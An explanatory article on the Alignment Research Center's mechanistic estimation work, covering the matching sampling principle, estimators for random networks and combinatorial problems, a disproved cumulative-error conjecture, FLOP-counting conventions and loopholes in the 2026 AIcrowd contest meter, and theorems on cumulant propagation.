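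Once the explanation has accounted for the structure, what remains is effectively random, and the estimator can check it directly. Suppose the explanation reduces the answer to the average of 1,024 random values, each 0 or 1, and the estimator has enough compute to check only $N$ of them. The best it can do is count each unchecked value as one half. Its mean squared error is then $(1024-N)/(4\cdot1024^2)$, compared with about $1/(4N)$ for plain sampling with $N$ runs.

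| Runs | Plain sampling | Check some, guess the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0039 | 0.00023 | 17 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 | 4 |
| 960 | 0.00026 | 0.000015 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 | no limit |

At a budget of 512, the estimator has complete information about the structure, but its advantage over sampling is still only fourfold. With a million random values and a budget of half a million, the advantage would again be fourfold. This is why the principle requires only that an estimator match sampling. ARC expects an estimator that can match sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on computations with a lot of structure, such as trained networks.

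The intuition, as Wu and colleagues put it, is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. The examples make that plausible when someone already knows the structure. Winer reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and passing it to an estimator, and says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

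### Finding the explanation during training

A good explanation is of little practical use if nobody can find it, so the 2025 post includes a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into parameters $\theta=T(s)$. The seed determines the initial weights and every random choice of training data. For each $T$ there must be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation $\pi=E(s)$ and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The limits on the estimator's time and error stay the same, except that the error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts.

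Since $E$ has the seed, it can follow training step by step and add to the explanation as training adds structure to the network. If explaining took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited computing power, so that $T$ can search for the worst parameters and $E$ for the most helpful explanation.

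Cryptography gives a reason to watch the training instead of studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer can learn nothing from the code except what the program does on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, the finished network might have a simple explanation that nobody could recover.

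The estimator may also be unable to check an explanation that comes from observing training. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random settings of the parameters and keeps the one with the highest average output. The explaining algorithm observes this search and can report that the high average was a fluke, but it may have no short argument that an estimator could use to verify this without observing the search too. ARC is content for the estimator to use the report without checking it. If the estimator had to check it, ARC would allow $|\theta|$ times as much time, but doubts that this would be feasible in practice.

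Christiano calls the search for explanations the much riskier of ARC's two bets. The history of mathematics gives him some hope that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, but he puts the chance below 50%.

Random networks avoid the issue. They fit the principle if $\theta$ is empty and the context $c$ is the weight matrices. The average over contexts is then an average over random networks, which is how ARC scores its estimators. With no parameters, there is nothing for $\pi$ to explain. In the "train and explain" version, training consists of drawing random weights, so the explaining algorithm has no time to do anything interesting. Success on random networks is therefore evidence that mechanistic estimators can handle randomness using as little compute as sampling does, but it doesn't test whether learned structure has a short explanation or whether anyone could find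 one.

Even for random networks, the principle is stronger than what ARC has proved. It applies at every tolerance, but Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the width stays fixed and $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero.

### Half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents

ARC has tried the principle on several other problems that have neither $\theta$ nor $\pi$. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) treats those in which the output is a product of simple factors, $M(c,x)=F(c_1,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)$, with random $c_1,\ldots,c_k$:

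- Random half-spaces: each $c_i$ is a random direction, and its factor is 1 if the point $x$ lies on the positive side and 0 otherwise. The average is the fraction of space on the positive side of all $k$ directions. It is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active.
- Random 3-SAT: each $c_i$ is a clause such as "$x_1$ or $x_5$ or not $x_9$". The average is the fraction of true-false assignments that satisfy every clause.
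- Random permanents: each $c_i$ is a row of a square matrix of random 0s and 1s, and $x$ is a random permutation that selects one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. The average product of the selected entries is the matrix's permanent divided by the number of permutations.

In each case the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result before going on. Two half-spaces are enough to show the effect. Let their directions be unit vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ with a dot product of 0.1, a typical size for random directions in 100 dimensions. If we presume independence, the probability that a random point is on the positive side of both is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.25$. The estimator instead replaces the first factor with its best linear approximation for Gaussian $x$, which is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,v_1\cdot x$. Multiplying this by the second factor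 and averaging gives

$$\frac14+\frac{0.1}{2\pi}\approx0.26592,$$

while the true value is $\tfrac14+\tfrac{\arcsin(0.1)}{2\pi}\approx0.26594$. Plain sampling would need about 275 million runs to have a typical error that small. Presuming independence is only as accurate as about 770 runs.

With more half-spaces the approximation errors accumulate, and a larger compute budget permits polynomials of higher degree. The degree $d$ is the largest for which $n^d\le1/\varepsilon^2$, so in 100 dimensions a budget of a million runs allows degree 3. The remaining factors come from a known distribution, so when simplifying, the estimator can calculate which features of the partial product are likely to affect the final average and keep only those. Finding the polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is too slow. ARC reduced this to about $1/\varepsilon^2$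 by building the approximation from Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian inputs.

For half-spaces and 3-SAT, the resulting estimators match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. For permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s, ARC's method is further behind sampling. Matrices of random $+1$s and $-1$s are trivial, because the products for different permutations are uncorrelated. For such a $20\times20$ matrix, always guessing zero has a mean squared error of $1/20!$, or about $4\times10^{-19}$, and sampling would need $20!$ runs to do as well. ARC's successes depend on symmetry in how the random problems are generated. In 2025 it still had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from a Gaussian distribution with an arbitrary covariance matrix.

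### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

For a time ARC believed something stronger, that a mechanistic estimator could always *strictly* beat sampling. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described this as a bold conjecture that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) makes a strict win precise using cumulative squared error, a single quantity that covers all compute budgets. If $E_N$ is an estimator's mean squared error when it can spend as much compute as $N$ runs, its cumulative squared error is the sum $E_1+E_2+E_3+\cdots$.

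For plain sampling the sum is infinite:

$$\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac{\sigma^2}{N}=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac12+\underbrace{\frac13+\frac14}_{\text{at least }1/2}+\underbrace{\frac15+\cdots+\frac18}_{\text{at least }1/2}+\cdots\Big)=\infty.$$

Each doubling of the budget adds at least $\sigma^2/2$ to the sum. The sum grows slowly, reaching about $14\sigma^2$ after a million terms and $21\sigma^2$ after a billion, but it has no upper limit. An estimator whose error was always 100 times smaller than sampling's would also have an infinite sum. For the sum to be finite, the error has to fall faster than $1/N$. Hilton and colleagues describe the required gain as a logarithmic speedup.

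The example with 1,024 random values shows why this seemed achievable. If we check some values and guess the rest, the errors added up over all budgets come to about 1/8, and the total would be about the same for a million values. Sampling's error after one run is already twice that total. The estimator's advantage may be only fourfold at a particular budget, but its total error over all budgets is finite, while sampling's is infinite.

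Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators with a finite cumulative squared error for several problems. One is estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random $k$-CNF formula, which generalizes 3-SAT to clauses with $k$ terms. Another is contracting random tensors, which generalizes matrix multiplication to arrays with more than two dimensions. A third is estimating the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, where the estimator works even in the worst case.

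They wanted the conjecture to be true because it offered a way to look for mechanistic estimators without defining "mechanistic". Whether an estimator strictly beats sampling is a formal question. If mechanistic estimators could always do so, researchers might find them by searching for any estimator that did, and AI systems are much better at working toward a formal target than an informal one.

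ARC had worked on the conjecture for about six months and was close to releasing a paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, as part of a collaboration between the two organizations. ARC announced this on December 4, 2026, and released the paper in roughly its original form. The researchers have verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They believe it reveals a fundamental obstacle rather than merely exploiting the wording of the conjecture.

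The construction is technical, and ARC has released only a short AI-generated summary of it. An input passes through many layers of random maps, each sending it from one state to another, and the output depends on its final state. Two paths that reach the same state under the same maps stay together from then on. An algorithm can therefore store some paths in advance, follow a new one until it meets a stored path, and jump ahead. It can then evaluate the function approximately with far fewer look-ups than if it followed every path to the end.

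The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how many random values an estimator looks up and ignores its other computation. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the main conjecture, which counts all computation, is "very likely false", but a complete disproof may require an unproven assumption that certain problems are hard to compute.

The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, because an estimator with an error of exactly $\sigma^2/N$ at every budget would satisfy the principle despite having an infinite cumulative squared error. Hilton and colleagues say that the result lowers their confidence in the principle only slightly, and they count it as stronger evidence against the hope of a simple formal substitute. But the principle is also harder to refute than the stronger conjecture, which was precise enough to disprove with a model. Anyone who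 found a computation on which every known mechanistic estimator failed would still have to show that no better explanation existed and that no undiscovered method deserved to be called mechanistic.

Cumulative squared error would have been an unreliable test of what is mechanistic even without the counterexample, because some samplers pass it. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its test points evenly, often has a finite total. Some samplers that use random points do too. Chopin (2022), in *Better than Monte Carlo (this post is not about QMC)*, discusses estimators that evaluate a function at random points and still converge faster than plain Monte Carlo. The simplest one divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal pieces and draws one random point from each. For the function $f(u)=u$, its mean squared error is $1/(12N^3)$, compared with $1/(12N)$ for plain Monte Carlo, and the errors at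 all budgets add up to about 0.1. Yet the method only averages the sampled values and relies on the rest being similar, which Winer's rule prohibits.

Hilton and colleagues still sometimes give AI systems the target of strictly outperforming sampling, because many of the mechanistic estimators they have found do so. But they no longer prioritize this line of research, which took ARC's researchers and visitors about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now call spending that effort a "strategic mistake", even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

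## How compute is counted on both sides

Under the matching sampling principle, an estimator gets about as much time as sampling takes. On random networks, ARC measures that time in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. The total can depend on how these operations are counted. For the ARC algorithm that uses the most compute, one counting choice changes the total by more than a factor of six.

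### Why operations and not seconds

An algorithm's running time also depends on the code and the machine that run it. Timing therefore favors sampling, which runs a network on many inputs at once. Nearly all its work is multiplying large matrices, and chip designers and library writers have spent decades making that fast. A new estimator usually starts as research code that nobody has optimized. Wu and colleagues count FLOPs so that their results depend less on such details. AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, which documents the software that measured compute in the 2026 contest, adds practical reasons. The count is the same on a laptop and a server, it doesn't vary from run to run, and the counts for separate steps add up.

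The drawback of counting FLOPs is that a slow operation counts the same as a fast one. A contest team called amalgonim, in *Where the closure family's floor actually is*, multiplied two 512 × 512 matrices in 32-bit and in 16-bit numbers. The contest software counted 268 million FLOPs each time, but the 16-bit version took 0.45 seconds and the 32-bit version took 0.03. FLOP counts also leave out the time a processor spends waiting for data. They also ignore how easily sampling can be divided among many machines, which need to communicate only once, at the end.

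### Counting forward passes and covariances

Multiplying an $n\times n$ matrix by a list of $n$ numbers takes $n$ multiplications and about $n$ additions for each of the $n$ results, or $2n^2$ FLOPs. A network with $L$ hidden layers has $L+1$ matrices, so one forward pass (one run of the network on one input) costs about

$$2n^2(L+1).$$

In a network with width 256 and 4 hidden layers, the matrix multiplications in one forward pass take $2\times65{,}536\times5=655{,}360$ FLOPs, so 10,000 samples take about 6.6 billion. The ReLUs add 1,024 operations per pass, less than 0.2%.

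Some people count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because many chips do both in a single instruction. The contest software first counted them as one and later as two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to measuring the compute used in training, also counts two, to match the way chipmakers report speed. The choice hardly affects a comparison with sampling if both methods are counted the same way and matrix multiplication accounts for most of the compute in each.

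Covariance propagation carries the mean and the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a layer's neurons. Multiplying the neurons by a weight matrix $W$ changes their covariance to

$$\Sigma' = W\,\Sigma\,W^\top.$$

Covariance propagation takes two products of $n\times n$ matrices per layer, at $2n^3$ FLOPs each, for a total of $4n^3$. A forward pass takes $2n^2$ per layer, so one run of covariance propagation uses about as many FLOPs as $2n$ forward passes. At width 256 this is 512 passes, or 336 million FLOPs with 4 hidden layers, and the method beats sampling only if its variance-normalized MSE is below 1/512.

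Symmetry reduces the total from $4n^3$ operations to $3n^3$, or 384 forward passes at width 256. The covariance of neurons 3 and 7 is also that of neurons 7 and 3, so the final matrix $\Sigma'$ has only about $n^2/2$ distinct entries, and the second product has to calculate only those. The intermediate matrix $W\Sigma$ isn't symmetric, so the first product still takes the full $2n^3$ operations.

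Higher orders work the same way. The cumulants of order $k$ form a tensor, an array with $n^k$ entries, one for each choice of $k$ neurons. The algorithm multiplies this tensor by $W$ once along each of its $k$ axes. Each multiplication takes $2n^{k+1}$ FLOPs, without using symmetry to reduce the count. The table below gives the FLOPs for this step on the highest-order tensor, then the count Wu and colleagues report for their whole basic algorithm. The last column includes only the terms shown.

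| Order $K$ | Multiplying by $W$, per layer | Without symmetric duplicates | Whole algorithm | Forward passes at $n=256$, $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2n^2$ | $2n^2$ | $4n^2L+66nL$ | 1.7 |
| 2 | $4n^3$ | $3n^3$ | $7n^3L+26n^2L$ | 730 |
| 3 | $6n^4$ | $\tfrac73n^4$ | $\tfrac73n^4L+252n^3L$ | 87,000 |
| 4 | $8n^5$ | $\tfrac54n^5$ | $\tfrac54n^5L+224n^4L$ | 14 million |

At order 2, the whole algorithm uses more than twice as much compute as the two matrix products, so ARC's code must do a comparable amount of other work, and a leaner version might halve the total. From order 3 upward, ARC can also store the largest tensor in a compressed, or factorized, form. At order 3, this changes the leading term in the compute from $\tfrac73n^4L$ to $30n^3L^2$, which is much smaller in wide networks but grows with the square of the depth.

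### Which side the conventions favor

Wu and colleagues obtained these formulas by running a FLOP counter on a few small networks, fitting a polynomial to the counts and checking that it was exact for other sizes. The counter extends the one in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, which ignores arithmetic done on one entry at a time. ARC added this arithmetic because cumulant propagation does much more of it than sampling, so the change favors sampling. The added arithmetic is a sizable share of the count. At width 256, the second term of the formula, which grows in proportion to the number of entries in the tensor, makes up 30% of the total at order 3 and 41% at order 4.

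The treatment of symmetry favors ARC. Its code stores every tensor in full and calculates the duplicate entries, but Wu and colleagues subtract these operations from the count. At order 2, the code performs a third more FLOPs in the matrix multiplications than they report. It performs 2.6 times as many at order 3 and 6.4 times as many at order 4. For entry-by-entry arithmetic on a fully symmetric tensor of order 4, the factor is about 24. They justify the subtraction by arguing that specialized code could skip the duplicates, but they haven't written that code. They also left out cleverer methods for symmetric tensors that might save even more. Counting everything the code does wouldn't eliminate a hundredfold advantage at order 2 or 3, but it could easily eliminate a tenfold advantage at order 4.

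Wu and colleagues also assume ordinary matrix multiplication in every algorithm. Strassen's method divides each matrix into four blocks and finds the product with seven block multiplications instead of eight, though it needs extra additions. It can be applied again to multiply the blocks. Samplers can use it too, because running a network on a batch of inputs also involves multiplying two matrices. In the contest, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) used it on a set of carefully placed test inputs. When amalgonim applied one level of Strassen's method to a batch of samples, the compute fell from 105.8 to 94.7 billion FLOPs. Since both sides could reduce their compute this way, the assumption probably doesn't favor either by much.

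Another convention overstates the compute needed for sampling by counting multiplications by zero. ReLU turns about half the activations into zeros, and multiplying by them in the next layer is unnecessary. A participant pointed this out in reply to AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!* and put the possible saving at a factor of 2. In amalgonim's test, using only the non-zero activations would have reduced 105.8 billion FLOPs to 61.6 billion, but finding and collecting them offset most of that reduction. The best practical scheme reduced compute by a factor of about 1.2.

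### ARC's results in seconds

Wu and colleagues also timed their algorithms against sampling on Nvidia B200 graphics processors, using networks of width 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers. Cumulant propagation still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but it generally did worse against sampling when compared by running time than by FLOPs. The paper reports no running-time advantage for deeper networks.

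Wu and colleagues explain that the code spends most of its time on a small fraction of the FLOPs, which run inefficiently in plain Python. Duplicate tensor entries also take time but are left out of the FLOP count. They expect better code to bring FLOPs and running time much closer together, especially in wide networks, where matrix multiplication makes up more of the work. That is plausible, since neither problem is inherent in the method, but nobody has yet shown it. For now, there is no demonstrated reason to replace sampling when estimating the average output of a random network with eight hidden layers on a graphics processor.

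### The contest's meter

The 2026 contest, which ARC ran with AIcrowd, offered prize money for the most accurate estimates within a compute budget. ARC could trust its own researchers to count compute honestly, but the contest was open to strangers, so it needed a meter that would hold up against people trying to get around it. AIcrowd built one called flopscope, which replaces NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work. Before running each operation, flopscope calculates the compute required from the sizes of the arrays. If that exceeds the remaining budget, flopscope does not run the operation.

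Flopscope counts an addition as 1 FLOP per entry and an exponential as 16, because a processor has to build an exponential from many simpler instructions. If a program declares a matrix to be symmetric, flopscope counts only the work on its distinct entries, so entrants received the same kind of reduction that ARC had applied to its own counts.

The compute budget allowed about 65,000 samples in both main phases, with each sample requiring one run of the network. Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. One run took 4.2 million FLOPs, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the budget at 272 billion FLOPs. Phase 2 used networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers. One run took $2^{25}$ FLOPs, so the budget of $2^{41}$ FLOPs allowed exactly 65,536 runs.

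Flopscope can't see calculations that a program does without it. In Phase 1, AIcrowd allowed these but charged for the time they took:

$$C = F + \lambda R.$$

Here $F$ is the number of metered FLOPs, $R$ is the time in seconds spent outside flopscope, and $\lambda$ is $10^{11}$ FLOPs per second. At that rate, 2.7 seconds outside flopscope would use up the whole Phase 1 budget. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest's main page, calls the rate "unfavorable", meaning that participants could expect to do better by using the meter.

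### How participants got around it

At the start of Phase 1, an operation counted as the same amount of compute in every number format. A complex number $a+bi$ holds two real numbers, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives $aw+bwi$, so participants could compute two products and have them counted as one. They could also pack two 32-bit numbers into one 64-bit number. Under the new rules in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), arithmetic on 64-bit numbers counts twice as much as on 32-bit numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers counts six times as much as multiplying two real ones, since it takes four multiplications and two additions.

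Copying and looking up data used to count as zero FLOPs, on the principle that the count should cover computation, not data movement. But this let programs look up results in a large precomputed table without adding to their FLOP count, so AIcrowd began counting 1 FLOP per entry copied and 4 per entry looked up. The counter also had ordinary bugs. williawa reported in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides* that the top entry at the time relied on one. Another bug gave certain empty operations a negative FLOP count.

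The most damaging loophole came from the charge for time. AIcrowd had set $\lambda$ to roughly the speed of one processor core, but each program could use 16 virtual processors. Some participants bundled their own compiled numerical libraries to run fast Monte Carlo sampling with unmetered operations, and were charged for only a fraction of the compute they used. Others noticed this in the public data. One participant calculated in the forum thread *Potential flopscope accounting bypass bug* that metered operations made up 93% of the charge for their own entry, but less than 0.1% for several entries near the top.

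On August 3, 2026, AIcrowd limited each program to one physical core. A participant who replied to the announcement reported that this changed the top scores roughly sixfold, but that time still counted for too little of the compute budget. A modern core can do about 150 to 200 billion FLOPs per second when multiplying matrices, and $\lambda$ counted each second as only 100 billion. AIcrowd answered a similar complaint by saying that most operations used less of the budget inside flopscope, except matrix multiplications of certain sizes. A sampler uses its budget on those multiplications. AIcrowd checked a random selection of entries and found that the vast majority didn't exploit the gap. The entries that did made sampling look better than it was, at least on the public leaderboard.

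Raising $\lambda$ would not have solved the problem. *Recommendation*, a participant's proposal to the organizers, explained that no single rate can be right, because the same processor runs some operations about 100 times faster than others. The participant had also seen identical files receive quite different scores depending on how busy the grading machines were. Counting time had made scores depend on hardware again, which counting FLOPs was supposed to prevent.

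Phase 2 therefore banned unmetered computation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the rules now count only metered FLOPs and prohibit compiled code, extra threads and bundled numerical libraries. A program may run ordinary Python for up to 0.4 seconds per network, but only to decide which flopscope operations to call next.

The time limit can rule out a method that divides its work into many small steps, however few FLOPs it uses, because the time spent in Python depends mostly on how many operations a program calls, not on how large they are. On amalgonim's computer, 512 small matrix multiplications took about 0.3 seconds longer outside the meter than 32 large ones with the same FLOP count.

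Flopscope also still undercounts some computation. A program can pack 32 true-or-false values into one integer and process them all in an operation counted as 1 FLOP. AIcrowd allows this because flopscope can't distinguish packed values from an ordinary integer, but ARC can disqualify a prize contender that uses the trick mainly to draw more samples.

### Costs outside the count

Neither ARC's counter nor flopscope counts memory use. A sampler can process one input at a time and store little more than the weights and a running total. Covariance propagation needs one extra matrix the size of a weight matrix. At width 256, a full tensor in 32-bit numbers takes 67 megabytes at order 3 and 17 gigabytes at order 4. At width 1,024, the order-4 tensor would take 4.4 terabytes. The factorized form is smaller but can still run out of memory. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey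 of the published methods, reports that the order-4 algorithm used up all 61.5 gigabytes of memory on a 16-layer network and all 122 gigabytes on a 32-layer one. Counting memory wouldn't change the result at orders 1 and 2 and would rarely matter at order 3. At order 4, memory can decide the comparison, because an algorithm that runs out of it gives no estimate.

Contest entries could also include tables and corrections that their authors had calculated in advance, and loading them used none of the compute budget. The census describes one participant who found that multiplying covariance propagation's estimates by 0.992 cut their MSE to about a third. Applying this correction takes almost no compute, but finding it requires networks whose true averages are already known. Another team fitted its coefficients on 160 public networks. AIcrowd had calculated the reference values for those networks,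 using about 15,000 times an entry's per-network compute budget on each one, or about 2.4 million full budgets in total.

If the team had needed an estimate for only one network, it would have done far better to use that compute for sampling. Spread over 24 million networks, the same compute would add only 10% to the amount used for each. ARC's published algorithms don't have this problem because their coefficients come from integrals over Gaussian distributions, not from fitting to reference values.

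Designing an algorithm also takes work, while plain sampling needs almost none. This hardly affects the comparison for random networks, because an algorithm designed once works for every new draw of the weights. It matters much more when people have to analyze each network separately, as ARC's researchers did with the 10-parameter network in AlgZoo. Their calculation matched tens of thousands of samples, but a laptop could have drawn those in well under a second, so sampling would win easily if the researchers' time counted. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle avoids this problem by limiting the compute used to find an explanation.

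Reusing an analysis can instead favor the estimator that reads the weights, though it makes little difference on random networks. Covariance propagation estimates the means of all the neurons at once, but so does sampling, and saved sample outputs can help answer later questions about the same network. Reuse would matter for a trained network with an explanation that took a lot of compute to find. Suppose finding it takes as much compute as a million runs of the network, after which each estimate takes as much as 100 runs and is as accurate as 10,000 samples. Each question then takes 9,900 fewer runs than sampling would, so after about a hundred questions the two methods have used the same total compute.

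## What has been proved for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, as the width $n$ of a random network grows, the basic cumulant propagation algorithm takes no longer than plain sampling to reach the same mean squared error (MSE), up to a constant factor. A version that stores its largest tensor in compressed form is faster by a factor of $n$. Both results are for networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Neither gives a width at which the advantage begins.

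### How cumulant propagation works

The algorithm starts from the input distribution, a Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance. It goes through the network one operation at a time, updating its estimates of the cumulants up to order $K$. After the last weight matrix, it returns the estimated means. Earlier researchers did this with means and covariances. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024), for example, used them to calculate how uncertainty about a network's input affects its output.

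Weight matrices cause no new error, because the formula $W\Sigma W^\top$ for the new covariance is exact, and so are its counterparts for the mean and the higher cumulants. The approximation comes at the activation function $\phi$, which the algorithm replaces with the first few terms of a Hermite expansion. For a neuron whose pre-activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expansion is

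$$\phi(z)=\hat\phi_0+\hat\phi_1\,(z-\mu)+\tfrac12\hat\phi_2\big[(z-\mu)^2-\sigma^2\big]+\cdots$$

The coefficient $\hat\phi_k$ is the average of the $k$-th derivative of $\phi$ over a Gaussian with that mean and variance. So $\hat\phi_0$ is the neuron's average activation and $\hat\phi_1$ is the average slope. For ReLU, the average slope is the probability that the pre-activation is positive.

With $K=1$, called mean propagation, the algorithm tracks the mean of every neuron and a single number $s^2$, the average variance of the layer. It begins with $\mu=0$ and $s^2=1$. At each hidden layer it does the following:

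1. Replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$, and set $\sigma_i^2=s^2\sum_j W_{ij}^2$ for each neuron $i$.
2. Let $Y_i$ be a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and calculate $a_i=\mathbb E[\phi(Y_i)]$ and $b_i=\mathbb E[\phi(Y_i)^2]$.
3. Take $a_i$ as the new mean of neuron $i$ and $\frac1n\sum_i(b_i-a_i^2)$ as the new $s^2$.

Covariance propagation, with $K=2$, tracks the whole covariance matrix. It replaces $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$, reads each $\sigma_i^2$ from the diagonal of the result, and calculates $a_i$ and $b_i$ as before. It also calculates the average slope $c_i=\hat\phi_1$ of each neuron. The new covariances are

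$$\Sigma_{ii}\leftarrow b_i-a_i^2,\qquad \Sigma_{ij}\leftarrow c_i\,c_j\,\Sigma_{ij}\quad(i\ne j).$$

In the earlier example with two neurons, mean propagation treats the activations as uncorrelated and gives 0.325. Covariance propagation multiplies the covariance of the pre-activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, which is 0.32, by the activation function's average slope at each neuron, which is one half. This gives an estimated activation covariance of $0.32/4=0.080$, compared with the exact value of 0.086. The final estimate is 0.291, close to the 0.288 that the exact covariance gives.

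### Why the error shrinks with width

In a wide network, the quantities that the algorithm leaves out are small. In the first layer, for example, the covariance of two pre-activations is $\sum_k W_{ik}W_{jk}$, a sum of $n$ products with random signs that mostly cancel. Its mean square is $n\cdot(2/n)^2=4/n$, so at width 256 a typical covariance is 0.125, compared with a variance of 2 for each pre-activation.

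Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound for every layer and order. Averaged over random weights, the squared cumulant of $r$ different neurons is at most of order $n^{1-r}$. An algorithm that stops at order $K$ leaves out cumulants of order $K+1$ and higher, whose squares are at most of order $n^{-K}$. This suggests that its MSE is also of order $n^{-K}$. Wu and colleagues prove this by showing, layer by layer, that the squared errors from earlier layers remain at most of this order as they pass through later ones.

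The bound doesn't hold when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, and this ruins the simplest version of the algorithm. If $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ are jointly Gaussian, the exact covariance of their activations is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Y_i),\phi(Y_j)]=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k^{(i)}\,\hat\phi_k^{(j)}\,\Sigma_{ij}^{\,k}.$$

For two different neurons, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, so terms with higher powers of it are smaller and the first term is a good approximation. In the two-neuron example, the first term is 0.080 and the second adds 0.006, which is nearly all of the remaining difference from the exact covariance.

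But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, which doesn't shrink with width. For a ReLU whose pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 1, the series for its output variance is $0.250+0.080+0.007+\cdots=0.341$. Keeping only the first term makes the variance 27% too low. Widening the network doesn't fix this, because the error has the same sign in every neuron and the next layer adds the errors up.

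Wu and colleagues fix this with what they call power cumulants. Instead of multiplying two truncated expansions of $\phi$, the algorithm treats $\phi^2$ as a function in its own right. The variance is then $b_i-a_i^2$, which takes only two one-dimensional integrals and is exact for a Gaussian pre-activation. The same method works for higher cumulants. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the activations of two different neurons, then

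$$\kappa(X_i,X_i,X_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^2,X_j)-2\,\mathbb E[X_i]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

Every covariance on the right is between different neurons, so the algorithm can truncate its expansion safely.

Odd values of $K$ need another correction. If every neuron in a cumulant of order $r$ appears an even number of times, the cumulant's mean square can be as large as $n^{2-r}$. With $K=3$, the target MSE is of order $n^{-3}$ and the algorithm leaves out fourth-order cumulants. Leaving them out is fine when the four neurons are all different, but $\kappa(X_i,X_i,X_j,X_j)$ has a mean square of order $n^{-2}$, which is too large by a factor of $n$.

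There are about $n^2/2$ such pairs, but the next weight matrix mixes the neurons so thoroughly that only the sum over all pairs matters at the required accuracy. The algorithm therefore tracks this sum, called the full trace, as a single extra number. With $K=1$, the full trace is the total variance of the layer, which is why mean propagation tracks $s^2$. ARC's experiments confirm that without power cumulants and the extra trace, the MSE stops shrinking as the width grows.

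### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues' first result, Theorem 5.1, fixes the number of hidden layers $L$ and polynomial activation functions $\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_L$. The weights $\theta$ are random with variance $2/n$, as before. The theorem states that there is an estimator $\mathbb G(\theta,\varepsilon)$ such that, for every output neuron $i$,

$$\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb G(\theta,\varepsilon(n))_i-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}[M_\theta(X)_i]\big)^2\Big]=O\big(\varepsilon(n)^2\big)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

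and $\mathbb G$ runs in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. The tolerance $\varepsilon(n)$ may depend on the width. It has to be positive and at most 1, and it may shrink no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times", and the constant may depend on everything that the theorem holds fixed.

Theorem 5.2 also requires $\varepsilon^2=O(1/n^2)$, and the estimator can then run in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$. Plain sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, since it needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs at about $n^2$ operations each. Cumulant propagation therefore matches sampling's running time up to a constant factor under the first theorem, and can be faster by a factor of order $n$ under the second.

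The limit on how fast $\varepsilon$ shrinks keeps $K$ bounded. A tolerance of $n^{-5}$ is allowed because a fixed order is enough to reach it. A tolerance of $2^{-n}$ would require ever higher orders as the network grew, and the proof doesn't control how the constants depend on $K$. For the same reason, the theorems don't cover the case where the width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

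The expectation over $\theta$ means that the guarantee is for the average random network, not for each one separately.

The restriction to polynomials is the most awkward condition, because nearly all of ARC's experiments use ReLU. Replacing ReLU with a close polynomial approximation wouldn't solve this. The polynomial has to stay the same as the width grows, so the error it introduces into the network's average output generally doesn't shrink, while the permitted error does.

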